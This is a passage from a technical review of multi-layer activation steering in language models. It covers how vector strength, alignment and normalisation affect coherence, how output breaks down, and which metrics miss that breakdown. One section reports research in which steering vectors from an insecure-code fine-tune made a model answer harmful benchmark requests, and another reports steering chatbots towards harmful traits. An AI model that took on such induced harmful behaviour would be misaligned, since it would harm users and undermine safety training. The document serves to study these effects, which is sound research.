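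Saadatinia and colleagues also varied the steering strength at the four Gemma layers, using whole numbers from −4 to 2. On toxicity, CircuitSteer stayed within the perplexity limits at all seven strengths. CAA did so only at zero, which leaves the model unchanged, and at one other strength, where it reduced toxicity by 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's best result of 0.113. If the CAA vectors are much longer than CircuitSteer's, whole-number steps are too coarse for them, and strengths such as −0.5 might have worked well.

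The same test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, favours CircuitSteer more clearly. CAA was usable at none of the six non-zero strengths, while CircuitSteer was usable at three and reduced sycophancy by 0.057. But this test did not include fractional strengths either.

When the researchers chose the best strength separately for each method, CAA usually worked better with more layers. In their main comparison, they applied CAA at the last three layers of each model. The table below lists every case where both versions of CAA had a usable setting.

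| Model and task | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic web text | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic web text | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 |

The perplexity ratio for three layers was between 0.83 and 1.00. Steering several layers with ordinary CAA vectors is therefore not harmful in itself, at least this late in the model, where a change can disturb only the few layers that remain.

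The experiment on Qwen3.5-27B leads to a similar conclusion. At strength −4, toxicity fell by 0.451 with CircuitSteer, 0.417 with CAA at several layers and 0.209 with CAA at one layer. CircuitSteer also reduced toxicity slightly more than multi-layer CAA at −3 and −2, but at −1 it reduced toxicity by 0.212, compared with 0.241 for multi-layer CAA. At every strength, CAA had about twice the effect at several layers as at one, so its vectors probably did not mostly cancel each other. CircuitSteer's perplexity ratio was between 0.90 and 1.01. The paper gives no perplexity for CAA on this model, so it is unclear whether CAA damaged the text.

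### Whether misaligned directions cause the damage

Alignment itself changes the dose. If k vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of c with one another, and the layers in between simply copy them, the length of their sum is

√(k + k(k−1)c)

| Average cosine of four vectors | Length of the sum |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0 (right angles) | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 1 (parallel) | 4.0 |

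If damage depended only on total length, well-aligned vectors would do more damage than poorly aligned vectors of the same length at the same strength. CircuitSteer's low perplexity must therefore come from something other than alignment, such as shorter vectors or directions that disrupt the model less.

Saadatinia and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by removing parts of their method. Each entry below shows the drop in the behaviour, with normalised perplexity in brackets. "Outside" means the perplexity was outside the accepted range. The steering strength was −3 for Gemma and −1.5 for Llama.

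| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No alignment rule | 0.088 (0.97) | outside | 0.073 (0.11) | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 (0.96) | outside | 0.024 (1.04) | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random projection instead of the SAE | 0.062 (1.01) | outside | outside | outside |
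| One middle layer only | 0.057 (0.94) | outside | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.193 (1.04) |

Gemma's sycophancy results are the best evidence for the paper's claim, because only the full method produced usable text. But the one-layer version also failed there, and interference between layers cannot explain that failure because only one layer was steered. Interference may not explain the other failures in the column either.

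For sycophancy on Llama, the one-layer version had a larger effect than the full method and a perplexity ratio much closer to 1. This is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of the full method's average on this task is about 0.01. Even at its best strength, the full method reached only 0.156. The extra layers seem to have made the result worse, which contradicts the paper's claim that all three components are necessary.

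On Gemma toxicity, the version without the alignment rule did slightly better than the full method, but the difference is well within the noise. A reduced version can also do better because all the versions ran at the same strength setting. Changing the set of features changes the length of their average, and therefore how strongly the model is steered, so a version may do better only because its actual steering strength happens to suit the task.

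Using only opposed directions weakened the effect in all three columns where the text stayed usable, as expected if the vectors partly cancel. But perplexity in those columns was no higher than with the full method, except on Llama toxicity, where the full method's ratio was as low as 0.12. Opposed directions therefore seem mainly to reduce the steering effect, and these experiments provide much weaker evidence that they also make text incoherent.

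### Collapse with well-aligned vectors

CAA vectors can be well aligned and still cause a collapse. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B at up to five layers and measured the probability of the target answer to yes/no questions about six personality traits. In the middle layers, where steering had the most effect, the CAA vectors of different layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, with values up to 0.92 for adjacent layers. Both averages are far above CircuitSteer's threshold of 0.10.

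The steered models also wrote explanations of up to 200 tokens, and a separate model, GPT-2 medium, was used to measure the perplexity of the text as a check on its quality. A case counted as severe if steering raised the perplexity by more than 100. Of 942 severe cases, 915 came from steering Llama towards a desire to create allies with every vector at strength 1. Of these, 30 occurred with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five.

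They also ran every combination with the strength divided by the square root of the number of layers, which gives each vector a strength of 0.45 for five layers. At this lower strength, the same trait on the same model almost never collapsed, and no combination other than the one that collapsed had more than 17 severe cases. With an average cosine of 0.65, five vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 4.2 at full strength and 1.9 at the reduced strength. Since the CAA vectors were the same in both conditions, the collapse seems to depend more on the total steering strength than on the number of layers or on conflict between the vectors' directions.

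But the other eleven pairs of model and trait rarely collapsed at full strength, so a large total is not enough by itself to cause collapse. Nelwan and Wicaksono also found that steering more layers can reverse the intended effect while the text stays coherent. In one test, they ranked layers by their average effect when steered alone and steered the same top layers for every question. For one trait on Llama, the probability of the target answer rose from 81.7% without steering to 89.2% with one layer, then fell to 88.7% with two and 73.6% with three. For another trait on Aya, it rose with each added layer, from 77.0% to 89.6%.

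They say the reversal happens because steering a layer that helps on average can still push the model towards the wrong answer on some questions. When they used the right answers to choose which layers to steer for each question, the score for the first trait kept rising, from 91.1% with one layer to 96.0% with two and 97.6% with three.

An exhaustive search over all sets of three layers suggests that steering a third layer is unnecessary for many questions. Among the questions that steering could still improve, the best set included one of the lowest three layers for about a third on Llama and 61% on Aya. Steering those layers does almost nothing, but every set had to contain three layers, so a harmless one was included to complete the set.

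### Every layer against one layer at equal toxicity

One way to avoid unequal doses is to adjust each method until the same amount of toxicity remains in the output, and then compare how fluent the text is. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) does this for a single-layer method and three methods that change the activations at every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, none of the every-layer methods produced more fluent text than the single-layer one. On Granite, the single-layer method produced more fluent text in several comparisons when one classifier measured toxicity, but no difference was significant when another classifier was used.

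Steering every layer made the text less repetitive, raising the share of distinct four-word sequences by 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers did not adjust these results for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Steering also made the models worse at predicting text that people had written. This test shows how far steering has changed a model's general expectations about language, independently of what the model writes. With every layer steered at strength 1, perplexity on online comments rose by 24 to 26% on Gemma and by 12% on Granite. Earlier papers had reported increases of only 1.5 to 7.2% on Wikipedia text for the same kind of steering on Gemma. The texts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a method that looks harmless on Wikipedia may still cause noticeable damage on other text.

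### Vectors trained for all layers together

Steering more layers helps more consistently when all the vectors are trained together. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* gave every layer a vector, starting at zero, and kept the model's weights fixed. It trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. For comparison, it also trained a vector at one layer at a time and fine-tuned the whole model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

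| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| All layers, trained together | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors at all layers came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning in both models. The models had to write out solutions, so their output must have stayed largely coherent. The gain over the best single layer was modest, at 2.8 points on Qwen, with 28 vectors instead of one, and 1.1 points on Llama. A poor choice of single layer lowered accuracy by much more. With a vector only at layer 23 or only at layer 24 of Qwen, accuracy reached only about 21%, which the paper attributes to the normalisation inside a later layer.

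These results are for answers sampled from the model's probabilities. When the model always picked the most likely token, several single-layer vectors matched the full set. The paper suggests that one vector can target the right mechanism but cannot make the model confident enough in its next token. Part of the benefit of steering more layers may therefore be greater confidence rather than a better method of solving problems.

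The separately trained vectors are nearly at right angles to the shifts that arrive from earlier layers. The researchers didn't measure this for the jointly trained set. If it holds there too, vectors at different layers can work together without resembling each other, and CircuitSteer's alignment rule is only one way to get compatible vectors. Joint training can find them directly, because the reward depends on the vectors' combined effect. The vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained jointly for personality traits also outperformed steering a single layer, by a much wider margin.

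A set of steering vectors that work well together can fail when the layers around them change. When the researchers moved the set trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model of the same size, accuracy fell below the unsteered model's. In most other pairings, the vectors kept some of their benefit. The researchers did not compare this with moving a single vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether sets are more fragile than single vectors.

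### Several behaviours at different layers

Steering several layers can also change several behaviours at once. The vectors then have different purposes, and it matters how much each one interferes with the others.

van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, ran an early test on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used CAA vectors for five behaviours and added each one at its own layer: myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, political sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. They varied one strength for all five from −2 to 2.

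Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when the researchers steered each one alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less stable. Agreeableness moved in the wrong direction at low strengths, and opposition to immigration responded only at low strengths. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it had barely responded to its own vector either. At higher strengths, the model began to give the same answer to every question. At strengths of −1 and 1, its accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

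Using a single strength for every behaviour probably made the results worse. When the researchers tuned each behaviour separately at layer 15, the best positive strength was 0.5 for agreeableness but 2 for myopia, so no single value suited both. They expected separate strengths to work better.

They also tried merging the five vectors into one, using a weighted or unweighted sum or average, and adding or subtracting it at a single layer. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. They had expected interactions between layers to be a serious problem, but found them less harmful than merging the vectors. The evidence comes only from one older model answering two-option questions, so we can conclude little from it about coherence in long answers.

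Merging doesn't always fail. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on giving a model several personas, describes an earlier method in which a sum of trained vectors preserved several behaviours. Another method averages the persona vectors to avoid the large change a sum produces, but averaging five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its original strength.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, 2026) chose the layer and strength separately for each attribute. They steered four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, a range that includes larger models than most studies in this field. In one experiment, they made the models answer English questions briefly and in another language. They scaled every vector to length 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

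Steering each attribute alone worked well. Steering both together worked for many languages, but results varied widely and were worse on average than asking the model for a short answer in the other language. Kang and colleagues suggest that overlap between the two vectors caused this. The vectors are almost at right angles in most layers but become slightly similar in late ones.

This explanation is uncertain because both vectors were added in the first half of the model, before the similarity appears. The comparison also uses the two vectors as measured at the same layer, so it doesn't show what the language vector looks like by the time it reaches the layer where the conciseness vector is added. The scoring method may also have contributed, since it counts tokens, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

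In this study, with every vector at length 1, the useful strengths were between 4 and 8 on the Llama models and between 40 and 80 on the Qwen models. The same strength can therefore be weak in one model and excessive in another.

Some overlap between steering vectors comes from the examples used to compute them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) removes overlap before adding the vectors at one layer, which makes steering more robust but does not eliminate interference. The activations for sycophancy and warmth remained hard to separate, probably because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. Applying the two vectors at different layers would not remove overlap caused by the examples.

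Even without overlap, behaviours can interact because the model is not linear. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start with a small weight change produced by fine-tuning for each behaviour. They calculate how quickly each layer's activations change as the weight change is gradually switched on, and use the average rate as that layer's steering vector. A behaviour's vectors at all layers therefore come from the same weight change. The researchers report more accurate control of both single and combined behaviours than with existing steering methods.

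Adding such vectors is still only an approximation. Kunda and colleagues show that the upper limit on the error grows with the square of the overall strength, so doubling the strength of every behaviour raises the limit about fourfold. The actual error may be smaller, but this growth explains why behaviours that combine well at low strength may interfere when the researcher strengthens all of them.

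In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) steered models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters towards up to eight harmful conversational traits, each at its own layer, to study how chatbots can harm people in a crisis. Steering towards a single trait at strength 2 already made responses incoherent, and they inferred that adding the others would make this worse.

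To fix this, they kept only the part of each vector that lies along directions in which the model's activations normally vary. They estimated these directions from 500 prompts. At strengths of 1 or 1.5, they found settings that expressed the traits while keeping the text mostly coherent. Removing part of a vector also makes it shorter, so some of the improvement may again come from weaker steering.

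## When steered output breaks down

The collapse that Nelwan and Wicaksono reported almost disappeared when they roughly halved the steering strength, so text quality can break down over a fairly narrow range of strengths. Normalisation, units that switch off, and the model's tolerance of small changes can all contribute to this. Some of the evidence comes from steering several layers and some from steering only one.

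### A strength sweep over sixteen layers

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) measured the breakdown while steering layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B together. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful in unrelated areas too. The researchers fine-tuned the model to write insecure code, then averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same programming requests. They added these vectors, one per layer, to the original model and gave it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A judge model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as coherent.

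At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. The number of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose to 27 at strength 2 and 117 at 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and zero at 5. It fell because most answers became incoherent, not because the model became safer. The mean coherence score dropped from 94 at strength 1 to 26 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5, where only four answers were coherent. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were harmful, so the steering still worked when the model produced coherent text.

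The paper shows the start of two failed answers to the same request. At strength 3, the answer began with the word "model" in angle brackets, repeated four times. At strength 5, it began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers.

As a rough estimate from the earlier algebra, steering sixteen layers adds 8.5 times the natural difference at strength 1 and 25.5 times at strength 3, assuming every layer contributes an equal share of that difference. The text did not break down at strength 1, probably because fine-tuning had changed the activations only slightly compared with the length of the residual stream vectors.

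In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues added the vectors only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. If they did the same in this sweep, the damage lasted long after the steering stopped. This would fit the token-to-token carry-over described earlier.

They also compared four narrow bands of layers at strength 3.

| Layers steered | Number of layers | Answers both harmful and coherent |
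|---|---|---|
| 19–23 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 21–24 | 4 | 14.4% |
| 22–25 | 4 | 33.6% |
| 24–25 | 2 | 0.3% |

A low percentage in this table can come from safe answers or from nonsense, so it doesn't show which bands produced nonsense. Moving the band up by one layer, from 21–24 to 22–25, more than doubled the percentage. Some of that increase may be variation between runs, because the paper's main comparison gives only 23.3% for layers 22–25 at the same strength on the same benchmark. Cao and colleagues conclude from the last row that steering higher layers does not produce the effect. But that band has only two layers, so steering it probably also made a smaller total change.

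The choice of vector also mattered. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code, added at layers 22 to 25 and again at strength 3, produced 313 answers, all coherent and none harmful. The vectors were not rescaled to a common length, so the secure-code vectors may simply have been shorter.

### Normalisation shrinks the original content

Each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the stream by the root mean square of its numbers, then multiplies each number by a learned weight (omitted from the example below). A large steering vector makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks everything in it, including the content the model needs to answer the prompt.

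Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and normalisation always rescales it to that length. The steering vector points along the third coordinate, at right angles to the original content.

| Steering adds | Stream before normalisation | Stream after normalisation | Original content left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 100% |
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 4, 1) | (2.94, 3.92, 0.98) | 98% |
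| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4, 5) | (2.12, 2.83, 3.54) | 71% |
| (0, 0, 10) | (3, 4, 10) | (1.34, 1.79, 4.47) | 45% |
| (0, 0, 20) | (3, 4, 20) | (0.73, 0.97, 4.85) | 24% |

If the added vector is r times as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the share of the original content left is

1/√(1 + r²)

For small r, the loss is about r²/2. A vector 10% as long as the stream removes only 0.5% of the original content, and one 20% as long removes 2%. This is one reason why weak steering can preserve quality over a range of strengths. The loss grows fastest when the vector is about 0.7 times as long as the stream.

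At high strengths, steering harder adds little to the steering part of the normalised stream but keeps reducing the original content. Between the last two rows of the table, the strength doubles, but the steering part grows only from 4.47 to 4.85 while the original content falls by nearly half. Methods that keep the stream's length fixed, covered in a later section, have a similar trade-off, because turning the stream towards the steering vector leaves less of its original content.

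Steering several layers can take a model out of the safe range even if each change is safe on its own. In the next table, each steering vector is 20% as long as the original stream, and the layers themselves add nothing to it.

| Layers steered | Content left if all vectors are parallel | Content left if all are at right angles to one another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 71% | 91% |
| 10 | 45% | 85% |
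| 16 | 30% | 78% |

The residual stream in a real model grows with depth, which slows the decline when the steering vectors have a fixed length. But the decline is smooth even in the simple case, so normalisation alone does not explain a sudden failure. Some part of the model must also respond sharply to a change in its input.

### Units that switch or saturate

Each MLP contains thousands of gates, which let a signal through when their input is positive and block most of it when the input is negative. Suppose a gate's input is 0.8 on ordinary text and steering lowers it by 0.3 per unit of strength. The gate stays open at strengths 1 and 2 but closes at strength 3, when its input falls to −0.1. Different gates open or close at different strengths, so their combined effect is abrupt only if many of them switch at nearly the same strength.

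Attention responds in a similar way. An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the one that matters is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is how far its score exceeds the other's. If this lead is 3, the token gets 95% of the attention. If steering lowers the lead by 1 per unit of strength, the token's weight changes as follows.

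| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the token that matters | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

The weight barely changes at first, then falls quickly, then levels off near zero. This levelling off is called saturation. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar when the components they studied stopped responding in proportion to large disturbances.

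Adding the same vector at every token also makes the tokens more alike. If two tokens' streams have equal length and are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0. Adding a vector r times as long, at right angles to both, raises it to r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.2 for r = 0.5, 0.8 for r = 2 and 0.94 for r = 4. Later layers then have less information to tell the prompt's words apart, so the output should depend less on the prompt. This may be one cause of repetition under strong steering, but that is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental result.

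### Stable regions with sharp edges

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that a small change in the residual stream barely affects the output of many trained models until it reaches a boundary, where the output shifts quickly. They call the areas between boundaries stable regions.

They mixed activations from two prompts, A and B, instead of using steering vectors. They recorded each prompt's residual stream at the last token after the first layer, then ran the model on A, replacing that activation with a mixture that moved from A's activation to B's in 50 steps. At each step, they measured how far the last layer's output had moved from its value for A.

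For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts about a dusty book that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar ones lie in different regions.

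They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. Making the replacement after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump in the middle.

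A region is much larger than the area in which no gate switches. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but there seemed to be only one boundary in the output. A few switched gates are therefore unlikely to break the text. The output seems to shift only when enough gates change together.

The later layers have a low combined gain inside a region and a high one at its edge, so a gain measured with a small change could badly underestimate the effect of a larger one. Steering at several layers may also counteract the absorption, because each addition pushes the stream again after the layers below have reduced the previous change.

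However, this experiment shows how a model moves from one normal state to another. Both ends of each path are activations that the model produces on real text, so crossing a boundary leads to a different sensible prediction. Strong steering can produce an off-distribution activation, one unlike those the model produces on ordinary text. Stable regions therefore explain a sudden change of subject or tone better than they explain nonsensical output. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but name Gemma as a notable exception. This matters because much of the evidence on multi-layer steering comes from Gemma-2-2B.

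### Inducing a trait and suppressing it

The strength at which text fails also depends on whether steering induces or suppresses a trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered one layer of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. Each vector was the difference in means between answers written under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. In both models and for all six traits, coherence fell at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the researchers induced a trait than when they suppressed it.

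They attribute this to how unusual the resulting activations are. Suppose ordinary answers lie at 0 on a line and answers written under the trait instruction lie at 1. Subtracting the vector from an instructed model at strength 1 takes it back to 0. Adding the vector takes it to 2, further than the instruction alone does. Subtracting too much overshoots 0 in the other direction, and coherence declined there too, but later.

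The experiment covers only single-layer steering, so the difference between suppressing and inducing a trait may not be the same with several layers. It still matters for interpreting multi-layer results, because Saadatinia and colleagues mostly suppressed toxicity, sycophancy and anger, which is probably safer, while Nelwan and Wicaksono's worst collapse came from inducing a trait. Results from suppression may therefore make multi-layer steering look safer than it is for adding a behaviour.

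Standard benchmarks largely failed to detect the breakdown. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered model's for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. On Qwen, perplexity rose by about the same amount in both steering directions, though coherence was much worse in one. On Llama, perplexity tracked coherence better. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell modestly, and only after coherence had begun to collapse.

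This conclusion relies on a judge model, which the researchers checked against three people. In 92% of cases, people agreed with the judge about which of two answers was more coherent. The judge had scored one answer in each pair above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the check provides little evidence about how well it scores the borderline answers that would mark the start of a breakdown.

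Izawa and colleagues suspect that steering in the residual stream, the usual place, is part of the problem. A difference-in-means vector taken there also contains differences unrelated to the trait, and a higher strength amplifies those too. They looked for the attention heads whose own output contributed most to the trait. In each model they found three, all in a single layer, and the same three scored highest for all six traits.

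They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream, using the highest average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour on Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7, while steering the stream after the MLP reached 17.8. Across all traits and both directions, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the stream just after attention worked better.

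This comparison holds coherence to the same standard, so a difference in vector length explains its result less easily than it explains results at equal strength. The result supports the idea that irrelevant content in the vector causes some of the damage. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found such heads in several layers, so even steering only the heads may require changing more than one layer in bigger models.

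### Whether distance from normal activations predicts failure

If off-distribution activations cause the breakdown, how far steering moves the residual stream might predict it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by comparing residual-stream changes of nearly equal size. They steered only one layer, but sometimes with several vectors at once.

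The experiment used three SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B, related to the philosophy of mind, disclaimers such as "as an AI", and wonder. The researchers subtracted either the philosophy feature alone at strength 1,000 or all three together at strength 500 each. They also added vectors of length 1,000 in 50 random directions. The prompts were three open questions about the model's interests and three practical requests: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre.

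The table gives the norm ratio, which is the length of the steered stream divided by the length of the unsteered stream, and the cosine similarity between the two streams. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered text.

| Steering | Norm ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Loops or near-empty text | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
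| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

At a norm ratio of 1.57, normalisation leaves 1/1.57, or 64%, of the original content. That equals the cosine because the added vector is nearly at right angles to the stream. The norm ratio and the cosine therefore give almost the same information here, so matching both is hardly stricter than matching one.

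The outputs differed in kind even though the distances were similar. When asked what fascinated it, the model with one feature subtracted replied with business talk about automation and "strategic patience". With three features subtracted, it wrote recipes that had the right layout but contained made-up codes in place of ingredients and amounts. With random directions, the model usually stayed on task, for example writing soup recipes that still mentioned tomatoes or olive oil.

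The samples are small. When all three features were subtracted, only seven answers contained placeholders, and four of those were among the 12 recipes. The 95% confidence interval for the placeholder rate in this condition is 4.8% to 18.7%. That is clearly above the interval for random directions, whose upper end is 0.54%, but it overlaps the interval for the single feature, 0.2% to 6.0%. The detector flagged six answers under random steering, but when the researchers read them, only one resembled a placeholder.

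A control with other features gives stronger evidence that distance alone does not explain the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made five more sets of three features that were active on the practical prompts but unrelated to the original topic. They closely matched the length of each set's combined vector to the original and subtracted it at the same strength. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders, but the share with loops or near-empty text ranged from 8 to 54% across the five sets.

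The sign of a steering vector can matter more than its length. On Gemma-2-2B, adding three features at strength 200 gave a norm ratio of 1.29 and caused loops or near-empty text in 21 of 36 practical answers. Subtracting them at the same strength gave a similar ratio, 1.24, but only one failure. Random vectors of matched length caused failures in 2 of 120 cases with one sign and 6 of 120 with the other.

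On Llama-3.1-8B, part of the difference between subtracting one feature and subtracting three came from the length of the combined vector. Subtracting three features at strength 10 caused loops or near-empty text in 20.8% of practical answers, while subtracting one at the same strength caused none. Raising the single feature's strength to match the combined length of the three caused failures in 12.5% of answers. With 24 answers per condition, the gap between 12.5% and 20.8% could be due to chance. Word variety was also similar at the matched length, at 0.27 for one feature and 0.30 for three. Random vectors of that length caused no failures and left word variety at 0.90.

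Distance still helps predict failure along a fixed direction. Subtracting the three original features from Qwen at strengths of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 gave norm ratios of 1.50, 2.48 and 3.56, and the share of loops or near-empty text was 4%, 31% and 51%. But a ratio that is safe for one vector may be unsafe for another. This is consistent with the earlier finding that later layers amplify some directions much more than others, which norm ratio and cosine at the steered layer don't capture.

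A model might also break down quickly without stable regions. Janiak and colleagues suggest that Gemma lacks clear ones, yet when the researchers added its three features together, none of its practical answers looped at strength 100, 58% did at 200 and all did at 400.

### Kinds of failure and the measures that miss them

No single measure catches every kind of failure in these experiments.

| Failure | Example | Measures that can miss it |
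|---|---|---|
| The same word repeated without a break | One word six or more times in a row | Perplexity, if lower always counts as better |
| Recycled phrases | "I ponder on the nature" in sentence after sentence | Loop detectors, perplexity |
| Repetition broken up by commas | "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings" | Loop detectors, perplexity |
| Near-empty text | A line-break tag and markers for the end of a text | Harmfulness scores |
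| Placeholders | A recipe with "Vc. 100+" as an amount | Loop detectors |
| Fluent text that drifts off the subject | A recipe that brings in human intelligence | Loop detectors, word variety |

Loop detectors look for simple patterns, so they can miss degraded text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used one that flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. When they added the disclaimer feature to Qwen at strength 500, the detector flagged none of the 96 answers. But word variety had fallen to 0.46 of its normal value, and only 12 answers passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

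Word variety also misses some broken answers, because an answer that stops early or contains random words can still use many different words. When the researchers subtracted three features from Qwen at strength 1,000, word variety was 0.95, close to normal, although the loop detector flagged 31% of the answers.

A perplexity check can accept repetitive text and reject a real change of style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used perplexity as one of the quality checks in an automatic search through 50 features for coherent changes of style. The only candidate the search found was repetition broken up by commas. The average log probabilities they give imply a normalised perplexity of about 1.1 to 1.2 for this text, well below the upper limit of 1.5 that Saadatinia and colleagues accept. The disclaimer feature failed the same check because the unsteered model assigned the new style a low probability,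 although the change of style was real in a minority of fluent answers.

Perplexity helped detect placeholders such as invented product codes, which are hard to predict, unlike repetition. The average log probabilities for the three-feature test imply a normalised perplexity of about 3, although the loop detector flagged only 4% of those answers.

Fluent but off-topic text is the hardest failure to catch by counting words. When the researchers strengthened a feature related to AI capabilities in Llama-3.1-8B at strength 10, between 50 and 80% of the answers to the practical prompts contained words from a list that includes "intelligence", "consciousness" and "human". The text had no loops, and its word variety was slightly higher than normal. A detector that measures only the answer's word patterns cannot flag a recipe for discussing consciousness, but a judge given the original prompt can.

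Steering can also change surface style. Izawa and colleagues compared answers by hand and found that those with low coherence often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially when the model was steered towards passion, humour or sycophancy.

Measures of the target behaviour can also make a breakdown look like success. Steering with one Qwen feature at strength 1,000 reduced the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary from 49% to 1%, but 89% of the answers had degenerated into loops or similar nonsense.

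### How sharp the breakdown is

The breakdown looks more sudden than it is because of how researchers measure it. When all three features were added to Qwen, no answers looped at strength 500 and every answer looped at 1,000. But the text was already worse at 500, where the practical answers had only 0.35 of their normal word variety and none passed the stricter test. A coherence threshold of 50 can also make the breakdown look sudden, because many answers may cross it within a small range of strengths even if each one declines gradually.

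Cao and colleagues tested only five strengths, so the decline between strengths 1 and 3 could be sudden or gradual. They warn that their results do not establish a phase transition (an abrupt switch from one state to another at a critical strength) or a best strength that holds in general. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that unsteered models fall back on a narrow vocabulary, but they avoid calling this an "attractor" because they did not test whether the model is drawn into a fixed state.

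Thresholds don't fully explain the decline, because the mean coherence score in the sixteen-layer sweep, which uses no cut-off, also fell from 94 to 26 between strengths 1 and 3. Izawa and colleagues also saw steep drops in average coherence when they steered one layer. Testing smaller increases in strength and scoring the answer to each prompt on a continuous scale would show whether individual answers fail suddenly or whether different prompts fail gradually at different strengths.

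## Choosing how many layers to steer, and which

Steering fewer layers limits how much the changes can accumulate, but researchers still have to decide how many to steer and which ones. Their procedures range from trying every layer in turn to picking new layers for each token the model generates. None of the studies below gives a maximum number of layers that holds across models, and several used one number without testing others.

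### Trying every layer

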